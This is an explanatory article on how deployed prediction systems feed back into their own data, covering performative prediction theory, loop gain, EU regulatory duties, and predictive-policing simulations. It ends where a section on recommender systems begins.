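# Assessing deployment feedback effects before a system is released

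## How a released model changes its users and its own data

A deployment feedback loop is a cycle in which a released model's outputs change its users or the data its developers collect, and that change alters the model's later inputs, training or outputs. These loops arise wherever people act on a model's output and developers keep learning from what people do, as in recommender systems, navigation apps, credit scoring, and chatbots whose developers train new versions on users' conversations. Forecasting the effects of a release therefore requires estimating how the model will change current conditions and how those changes will later affect the model. The data needed to measure the later effects do not exist before launch, so developers rely on indirect evidence from earlier systems, simulations, recruited testers, old logs, small retraining experiments and gradual release.

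The problem is older than machine learning. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast sets off economic activity and so changes the outcome it predicts. Weather forecasts do not have this problem because they do not affect the weather.

### One round of the loop

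A video app might retrain its recommender every night. For each video, the model outputs a score estimating how likely a user is to click on it. A rule then turns the scores into a decision, such as showing the user the ten highest-scoring videos. The user chooses among those ten, and may over time come to like what the app keeps offering. The app records clicks and viewing times, but it has no such data on the thousands of videos the user never saw. Overnight, the developers retrain the model on the enlarged record, which changes the next day's scores. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feedback loop on social media, in online shops and in navigation services, where users' choices produce training data for recommenders, which then influence the choices used in the next round of training.

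The feedback loop usually closes through retraining, but a frozen model can have one too. If the app uses a user's recent clicks as an input to the model, today's recommendations affect tomorrow's scores even though the model does not change.

How people act on a model's prediction often determines whether it becomes self-negating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model, both of which estimate the probability of a bad event. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon be back. Staff give high-risk patients extra follow-up care, which prevents some of the returns, so the prediction partly negates itself. The other estimates the risk of death. If doctors respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, they can cause the death that the model predicted.

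Few outsiders can observe a full round, in which the system makes recommendations, users react, and developers retrain the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the usual datasets record users' choices at one moment and lack the recommendations that came before them. Researchers also do not know how often platforms retrain. A complete record would cover all three steps of every round.

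### Five places where the loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what the decision changes. They treat a decision system as a chain. A person arrives, has certain characteristics, yields measurements, receives a prediction and a decision, and later produces an outcome that may enter the training data. The decision can act back on five parts of this chain, and a review of 24 papers on feedback and fairness supplied examples for each:

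- A sampling loop changes who uses the system. Voice assistants work better for native speakers than for others. When disappointed non-native speakers give up on them, new training data come from native speakers only, and the next version may serve everyone else even worse.
- An individual loop changes the people themselves. A reader's opinion on a political issue shifts with the articles that a news recommender promotes.
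- A feature loop changes a measurement of a person and leaves the person as before. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, and that score enters the lender's model at the next application.
- A model loop changes which cases enter the training data. A hiring model receives data on the skills of the applicants whom the employer hired and on nobody else, much as predictive policing software receives crime records only from districts that officers patrol.
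- An outcome loop changes the event under prediction. A bank that expects a default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Knowing the type of feedback loop helps a developer decide what to measure. For a sampling loop, it is useful to measure the rate at which different groups leave. Detecting an individual loop requires tracking users' opinions or habits over time, preferably outside the product. In a model loop, the developer lacks information about the cases the system rejected, and the direct way to get it is to accept some of them anyway. Lending can involve all five types at once, so a single overall measurement may combine several effects, some of which offset each other.

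A feedback loop is not necessarily harmful, since it can remove a bias as well as create one. Pagan and colleagues simulated a simple recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, one group was less interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers came from each group in proportion to its current share. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed near that level. In the feature version, both groups had the same average interest, but the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As click histories accumulated, the error fell to about zero after 50,000 steps. Because the researchers chose the rules of the simulation, these results show that both effects are possible, but not how large either would be on a real platform.

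People can also adapt strategically to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feedback loop. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit lines to look more creditworthy, which changes the model's input features but not the applicant's ability to repay. A student who studies harder after reading a college's published admission criteria, however, becomes better qualified.

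A released model can also change the behaviour of people who never appear in the data as users. A video producer who notices that the recommender favours long videos will make longer ones, which changes the videos available to recommend even if viewers' tastes stay the same. Sellers likewise adjust their product descriptions, and publishers adjust their headlines. People who post a chatbot's text on the web alter the training data of later models, which in the extreme case degrades those models (model collapse). Many of these responses probably take longer than a viewer's click, since a producer has to notice the pattern and then make something new, so a two-week test can end before they begin.

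### Why a held-out test misses the loop

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, a part of the existing record that they exclude from training and use only for testing. This test measures how well the model predicts cases from the period the record covers, when people were responding to the old system or to no system at all. Two candidate models can therefore score identically and still change users' behavior in opposite ways after launch.

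Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the gap as an identity. Let φ (phi) stand for the model now in use and θ (theta) for the candidate. D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that each model produces when it is the one in use, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The left side is the candidate's error after launch. A held-out test estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the candidate's error on data from the current system. The bracketed term is the effect of deployment, and data from D(φ) alone do not determine it. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error on old data but does not help estimate the effect of deployment.

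The bracketed term can be negative, in which case the model does better after launch than the test suggested. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. A platform can reduce its error by learning what people want or by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Good accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence that there is no feedback loop. If a hospital stops treating patients with a high predicted risk of death, its records will confirm its predictions. The voice assistant's measured accuracy may rise once the speakers it misunderstood have left, because they no longer contribute to the test data.

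Comparing errors before and after launch does not isolate the model's feedback effect, because other things change too. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts that a model causes from outside ones, such as an ageing patient population. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to compare people in similar circumstances who received different predictions. Logs from an earlier deployment sometimes contain such cases.

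### Gain

In the simplest case one number describes the strength of a loop. Suppose a new recommender adds 10 minutes a week to the time that an average user spends on some topic, before any feedback. This is the direct effect, a. Because users watch more of the topic, the next retraining makes the model recommend more of it, and viewing rises again. The gain g is the fraction of a change that comes back as a further change after one trip round the loop. If θ(t) is the total increase after t rounds of retraining, then

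θ(t+1) = a + g·θ(t), with θ(0) = a = 10

For g = 0.5, the values are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. Once there, the value stays at 20 because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. In general, solving θ = a + g·θ gives θ = a/(1−g), so the total effect is 1/(1−g) times the direct effect, a.

With g = 1, every round adds another 10 minutes, so the total goes 10, 20, 30 and so on. With g = 1.1, each addition is larger than the last, and the total goes 10, 21, 33.1. Neither total levels off. A real audience has limited hours in the week, so growth must eventually stop, and Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of saturation can stabilise a reinforcing loop (one that enlarges an initial change). The linear rule then describes the early rounds but fails in later ones.

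A balancing loop, which shrinks the initial change, has a negative gain. If users tire of the topic and g = −0.5, the sequence goes 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settles near 6.7. At g = −1 it never settles, and the values alternate between 10 and 0. Under this rule, the values settle only when g is between −1 and 1.

For forecasting, the trouble sits close to 1.

| Gain g | Minutes after one retraining | Final minutes | Total as a multiple of the direct effect | Retrainings needed to reach 90% of the final value |
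|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 100 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 200 | 20 | 44 |

A developer who estimates the gain at 0.8 when it is actually 0.9 forecasts a total of 5 times the direct effect instead of 10. One round of retraining is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a direct effect of 10 minutes would grow to 18 minutes with a gain of 0.8 and 19 minutes with a gain of 0.9. The difference becomes obvious only after many rounds. With weekly retraining, a loop with a gain of 0.9 takes about five months to show 90% of its effect. Small errors in the gain matter less when the loop is weak. Raising the gain from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the multiple from 2 to 2.04, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the multiple from 10 to 11.1. If the evidence can only place the gain between 0.8 and 0.95, the forecast has to give a range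 of 5 to 20 times the direct effect, because a single figure would be misleading.

### Performative prediction

A real model has many parameters, and the people who respond to it can change in many respects at once. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the loop in general form. Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. The symbol θ now stands for the model's whole list of parameters. The distribution map D(θ) assigns to each θ the distribution of cases that appears once that model is in use, where a case z consists of some features and an outcome. Retraining means collecting cases under the current model, fitting a new one to them and deploying it:

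θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ(t))

Here ℓ, the loss, is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the map with a credit-scoring simulation. Loan applicants can alter some features, such as the number of open credit lines, with some effort. Each applicant shifts every such feature by ε (epsilon) times the weight that the bank's model puts on it, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk of default. These changes don't affect whether the applicant would repay. A large ε means that features are easy to change, so a modest change in the model's weights shifts the whole pool of applications.

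Convergence in the general case depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models lie a distance d apart, the distributions they cause lie at most ε·d apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance: the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
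- β (beta), the smoothness of the loss, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ (gamma), the strong convexity of the loss, is a minimum for its curvature in the parameters. With a large γ the loss is a steep-sided bowl, and its lowest point moves little when the data shift.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it is already optimal for the data it causes. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. This ratio takes the place of the gain g, but it is an upper bound, so a particular system may settle faster than the ratio implies, or settle even though ε exceeds γ/β. With finite samples, the proof needs a stricter limit, ε < γ/(2β), and retraining then reaches only the neighbourhood of the stable point.

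Without such conditions the guarantee fails, and Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples for each assumption. In one of the simplest, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists because the outcome jumps at ½. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can always come true despite its own influence, provided that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

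To check the condition before a launch, the developer of a simple model can work out β and γ from the chosen loss and the range of the data. The sensitivity ε has to come from evidence about how people respond. Jessica, in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, doubts that small changes to a model always bring small changes in response, so ε may not be small even when the model changes little. Her example is a person who supervises a model's recommendations. If an update conflicts noticeably with what the supervisor has come to expect, the supervisor may stop trusting the model and make every decision alone, even if the update is more accurate.

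In the basic framework, D(θ) also depends only on the model now in use, so the same model would produce the same data in its first month and its tenth. But users form habits, lose trust or leave over time, which changes the data. Later extensions of the theory let the data depend on the previous state as well.

The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the 2020 theorem does not cover most current systems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the distribution map so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic, since users see the predictions and not the weights. For models that update continually, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability under any distribution map if the updating algorithm has sublinear regret,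 which means that its average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This result must also hold for the example that alternates between 0 and 1, where no single model is stable, so stability there can only belong to a mixture of models over time. The practical gain for a developer is limited, because proving that updating will settle does not show where it will settle or what users will be like by then.

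### A stable point and the best achievable model

Retraining can settle on a model that is not the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that it causes itself, and they use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Before each toss, the model is given a feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ (mu) is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Retraining gives θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t), which is the viewing-time rule with μ as the direct effect and ε as the gain. It settles at the stable point θ = μ/(1−ε), whereas the optimum is θ = μ/(1−2ε).

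When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable point is θ = 0.25. The model then predicts heads 75% of the time when x is +1, which matches how often heads come up, and its average squared error is 0.1875. At the optimum, θ is one third. The model predicts heads 83% of the time when x is +1 and heads come up 77% of the time, yet the error falls to 0.1833. Exaggerating the prediction lowers the error because it pushes the coin further from an even chance, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The optimum is defined by lowest error, so it isn't necessarily better for the people the predictions affect.

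The coin example also shows how much held-out error can differ from error after deployment. Suppose the current model always predicts 50%, so that θ is 0. A developer trains a replacement on the resulting data and gets θ = 0.2, with a held-out error of 0.21. After deployment, the error is 0.194. The test correctly measured the error on the old data, and even an unlimited amount of that data would have given the same result.

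The difference between stable points and optima matters less when the loop is weak. If the loss is strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, so the two get closer as the sensitivity ε falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point in a strong loop to an echo chamber, because data collected there are always consistent with the model, even when a quite different model would have a lower error. A stable system can also still cause harm. When Pagan and colleagues simulated an individual loop, in which recommendations shifted users' interests, the system settled into a state where those interests were polarised.

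### European rules that call for an assessment

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove the risk that biased outputs enter the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as they can, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 34(1) of the European Union's *Digital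 Services Act* (2022) already applies, though its general duty does not mention feedback loops. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, according to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). ChatGPT was designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to its search function. Neither Article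 15(4) nor Article 34(1) prescribes a method for estimating a feedback loop.

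## Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. The most common systems forecast where crime will happen, and commanders use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Officers on patrol notice some crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and the new records go into the next forecast. If commanders respond by sending more patrols to the same streets, police may keep finding crime there even when other streets have just as much. Researchers have simulated this feedback loop many times, and police departments have tested the software in randomised trials, so there is some field evidence to compare with the simulations.

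### How PredPol forecasts crime

PredPol became one of the largest American vendors of such software, and it was one of the few to publish its algorithm. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a version that divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in one square at time t. The background rate μ reflects lasting features of the place. The sum covers past crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each temporarily raises the risk, since burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and ω is how quickly the added risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 crimes per day to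 the forecast at first and about half as much a week later. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

In a trial in Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these quantities every morning from the previous 365 days of records. It then ranked the squares and mapped the top 20 for each patrol shift.

The formula has no term for patrols, so if officers record more crime in a square because they spend more time there, the model counts the increase as a rise in crime. How often this happens depends on where the records come from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for example by calling 911. Residents can report a crime from any neighbourhood, but officers discover crimes only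 in places they visit. A burglary victim can call the police, but drug possession has no victim to report it, and most records of it come from officers' own activity.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use independently of the police, they first combined a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. This gave an estimated number of drug users in each grid square. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. But two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

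Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the three groups. This run had no feedback loop because the simulated patrols did not change the records. The ratios therefore measure how far the algorithm passes on a bias already in its data.

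In a second run, Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares then diverged further from the rate elsewhere than it had in the first run. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase to represent officers looking for additional arrests while on patrol, and did not derive it from field data. The run therefore shows the direction of the effect, but the size depends on that assumption.

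Critics questioned whether the homes of drug users indicate where drug crimes occur. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* gives two answers. First, about 65% of the incidents in the police data involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near a person's home. Second, the feedback loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative crime data become unrepresentative once police find additional crime in the places the algorithm selects. The second answer addresses the criticism only for the run with feedback, since the comparison of policing with drug use by race still depends on the survey estimates.

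### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically where such a loop ends. They reduced the city to two areas, A and B, with a single officer, and represented the crime records as an urn containing red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
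3. If the officer discovers one, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of area A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so an area with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the visits.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The correct split is then 50–50, but the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share of red is about 62%, give or take a few percentage points, so the imbalance in the original records persists even though the crime rates are equal. The gain of this loop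 is exactly 1, which means an early lead neither grows nor fades on average. An officer who instead chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day would eventually collect records showing equal rates.

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share goes to 100% instead. When the officer splits the visits evenly, B supplies 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 52.4% of the visits, it supplies 54.8% of the new records, because it now has more visits as well as more crime per visit. The same thing happens at every higher share, so B's share keeps rising until it gets all the visits.

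The proof establishes the final state but not how long it takes to reach, which is extremely long when the rates are this close. In a large urn, each colour grows in proportion to its own number of balls, so B's pile grows by about 11% while A's grows by 10%. If the piles start equal, B's has to grow 31-billion-fold (9 to the power of 11) before it holds 90% of the balls. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more, or when the model drops old records, since recent patrols then make up a larger share of its data.

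### The Oakland numbers

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the region that had the most recorded drug incidents with the runner-up, and then with a region chosen at random. The starting numbers of balls were the incidents in the police records, which were 609, 379 and 7 for the three regions. For the true crime rates, they used the estimated drug incidents per day, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first region should therefore get 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second, and 61.0% when paired with the random one. A department going by the old records alone would have sent it 62% and 99%.

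Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When only discovered incidents entered the urn, the first region's share moved towards 100% in both comparisons over 1,000 simulated days. A calculation from the average rates suggests that its share would pass 90% after a little over two years in the comparison with the second region.

Most departments also receive reports from residents. Let x be the first region's share of the patrols, and suppose that residents report crime at the true rate whether or not an officer is nearby. With equal weight on discovered and reported incidents, the first region contributes records in proportion to 3.69x + 3.69, and the second in proportion to 2.82(1 − x) + 2.82. The share stops moving when it equals the first region's share of the new records:

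x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

The solution is x = 0.599, or about 60%.

| Records in the urn | First region's long-run share against the second | First region's long-run share against the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported, equal weight | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Reports from residents thus cut the error in the first comparison from 43 percentage points to 3. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but a stable error of 3 points is a much smaller problem than a runaway loop. The forecast of a runaway loop therefore depends heavily on the mix of records, which a developer can check before launch. The improvement also depends on residents in both regions reporting crime at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues call a strong assumption.

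They then replaced the urn model with PredPol's own algorithm, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 simulated years, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. The problem seemed to persist even with many reported incidents.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

The proposed correction filters the data without changing the algorithm. It discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose that areas A and B have the same crime rate, and that police go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%. If daily patrols would discover 100 incidents in either area, police discover 90 in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves nine from each, so the remaining records correctly show equal crime.

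Survey statisticians use a similar method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to people who were more likely to enter the sample. Weighting would waste less data than the discarding rule, which throws away 82% of the discovered incidents in this example. When the model also learns from residents' reports, the department applies the rule only to discovered incidents and counts reports from the unvisited area at full weight. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm then moved close to the correct shares, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

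The correction works only if officers discover crime at a rate that matches the true crime rate in each area. If officers in A search more people and find twice as much crime per visit as officers in B, the corrected model will still estimate twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may fail without this assumption. The correction also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. In their PredPol simulation, officers were sent to a region drawn at random based on the forecast, so both regions kept getting visits. If a map directs patrols only to the top 20 squares, most of the city gets no directed patrols, and discarding records from the busy squares can't replace the records missing elsewhere.

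### What the Los Angeles trial tested

PredPol has disputed that the Oakland simulation applies to its product. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company says it uses no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Defenders of the software also argue that patrols prevent crime instead of uncovering more of it. In a Pittsburgh trial of a different forecasting model, officers made only 4 arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence of a reduction in crime. Where patrols deter crime, the feedback loop is partly balancing, because more patrols lead to fewer recorded crimes and a lower forecast for that place.

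The Los Angeles Police Department tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst independently produced maps of 20 squares, and officers received one of the two at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols following the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4% at average patrol levels. The estimated effect of the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

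Mohler and colleagues also looked for the balancing effect. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) on days when officers followed the analyst's map, and 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when they followed the algorithm's. A lower share is expected if patrols deter crime, but chance could easily produce this difference.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same trial to examine the race of people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. Black and Latino people made up 88% of the arrests counted inside the squares on analyst days and 90% on algorithm days. There were only 169 arrests inside the analysts' squares, so the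 test could have missed a modest difference.

Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled on algorithm days, but reported crimes there rose by about as much or more. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. The comparison was with the department's existing practice, so the result does not show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased.

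The trial could not reveal a slow feedback loop of the kind in the urn model. The algorithm learned only from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so additional arrests for other offences did not enter its data. The analysts and the algorithm also worked from the same department's records, so if patrols had gradually distorted those records, the distortion would have affected both the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. The longest of the three experiments lasted only 239 days. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of data and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences. They also accept that reported crime could produce its own loop, which would favour places where residents call the police.

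### Unequal reporting and the choice of model

Crime records remain inaccurate even without arrest data, because many crimes are never reported to the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite 2018 survey figures from the United States, where victims or others reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting rates can also differ between neighbourhoods. To study the consequences, Akpinar and colleagues used a survey that asked about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some so that the share remaining matched the district's reporting rate.

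In a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, a PredPol-style model trained only on reported crimes moved predicted hot spots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts where people reported more. A simple moving average of past crime counts had the same problem. The simulated crimes came from the same type of model that was later fitted, so a poor choice of model cannot explain the error. The simulation included no patrols, so it had no feedback loop either. A department could therefore stop patrols from influencing its data and still send officers to the wrong places.

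Correcting this bias requires local reporting rates, which police records do not contain. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas that look similar in the crime records and flags those with unusual reporting patterns. Auditors can use these flags to decide where to look, but according to the paper, an unusual pattern is not an estimate of the crime missing from the records.

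Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, attribute more of the problem to the model. They simulated PredPol on three data sets: crimes scattered at random, mostly random crimes with two real hot spots, and records from Kent in England. Police went to the ten regions with the highest forecasts. After 48 simulated days, clearer hot spots had formed in all three cases, including the fully random one. When the researchers removed the feedback from the random data, no hot spots appeared.

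Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, doubt that the experiment shows the model is the cause. With only enough police for ten regions, some areas must get patrols and others none, even if the model ranks them all equally. Removing the feedback also changed the data, not the model. The experiment fits the urn result better than a claim about PredPol alone, since in both cases an area that gets slightly ahead in recorded crime by chance attracts patrols, and the patrols produce records that keep it ahead.

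### The Baltimore comparison

Most of these studies do not compare predictive policing with the method it replaces. Hot-spot policing also sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, so it can have the same feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of Baltimore that used real crime records. They used PredPol for predictive policing and a smoothed map of crime density for hot-spot policing, with one version of the map based on the last month of records and another on a year or more.

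The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each morning an algorithm allocated officers to neighbourhoods based on the crimes known so far. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers detected 75% of crimes and three detected 87.5%. Detected crimes, and any that residents reported, entered the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined either 40 or 400 officers, either all types of crime or aggravated assault alone, and either no reports from residents or reports of 40% of crimes.

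PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was also smallest under PredPol in five settings when measured by average police share, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its advantage shrank over time. Police became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the long-term map. PredPol's bias also grew faster on most measures. By the last day, the long-term map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. An evaluation that stopped after a month might therefore have favoured PredPol more strongly than one that ran for a year.

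The direction of the racial bias depended on the type of crime. With aggravated assault records, PredPol increasingly directed police towards Black neighbourhoods. With records of all crimes, it shifted police towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime in Oakland is therefore a poor guide to the direction of bias in another city with different data. The amplification was less steady than in the urn model because the location of real crime changed during the year. When reports began to come from a different part of the city, inequality could fall for a while before rising again.

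The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If earlier policing missed more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, the fairness measures are wrong too, so any tilt towards White neighbourhoods is only relative to recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, although Akpinar and colleagues found that differing rates were a problem in Bogotá, and they assumed that patrols do not deter crime. Adding deterrence would weaken the feedback loop, at least for crimes that patrols prevent.

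### When the warnings came

All of these simulations came after police had begun to use the software. The Los Angeles Police Department began exploring predictive policing in 2008, and its officers were patrolling PredPol's squares by November 2011. Lum and Isaac published their warning nearly five years later, in October 2016. The urn model followed in 2017, and the studies by Akpinar and Chapman in 2021 and 2022. Baltimore began to use predictive policing around 2018, eight years before the study by Semsar and colleagues. They write that the city had not evaluated the system's likely long-term behaviour before using it.

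Much of this work could have been done earlier. The urn model requires only two crime rates, a starting set of records and the proportion of incidents that officers discover themselves. Lum and Isaac used arrest records from 2010 and a survey from 2011. Semsar and colleagues recommend running a local simulation before adoption, and police forces are still deciding whether to adopt these systems. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop where all three groups that scored hot-spot forecasting rated it a medium risk, suitable only for specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

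None of these studies measured a runaway loop in the field. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, attributed the shortage of independent reviews to the companies' refusal to publish their raw data, and noted that Lum and Isaac had not used any predictions that police received. The closest evidence comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler and colleagues found that 97% of the algorithm's squares reappeared on the next day's map and 62% were still there after 30 days. Analysts repeated 27% of their squares the next day and 3% after 30 days. A feedback loop would produce this persistence, but so would a model that correctly identifies lasting hot spots. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a complete record of every round, with discovered and reported crimes kept separate. Mohler and colleagues recommended adding patrol times and locations to future models, which would have required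 departments to collect part of this record.

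## Feedback in recommender systems

Researchers have run many more field experiments on recommender systems than on predictive policing, because a platform can easily show different recommendations to randomly chosen users. Most of these experiments lasted between two weeks and three months. A recommender can create three feedback loops, which work at different speeds: users' choices become data for the next round of training, exposure to recommendations may change what people want or believe, and producers adapt to what the system promotes.

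### A forecast from 2009

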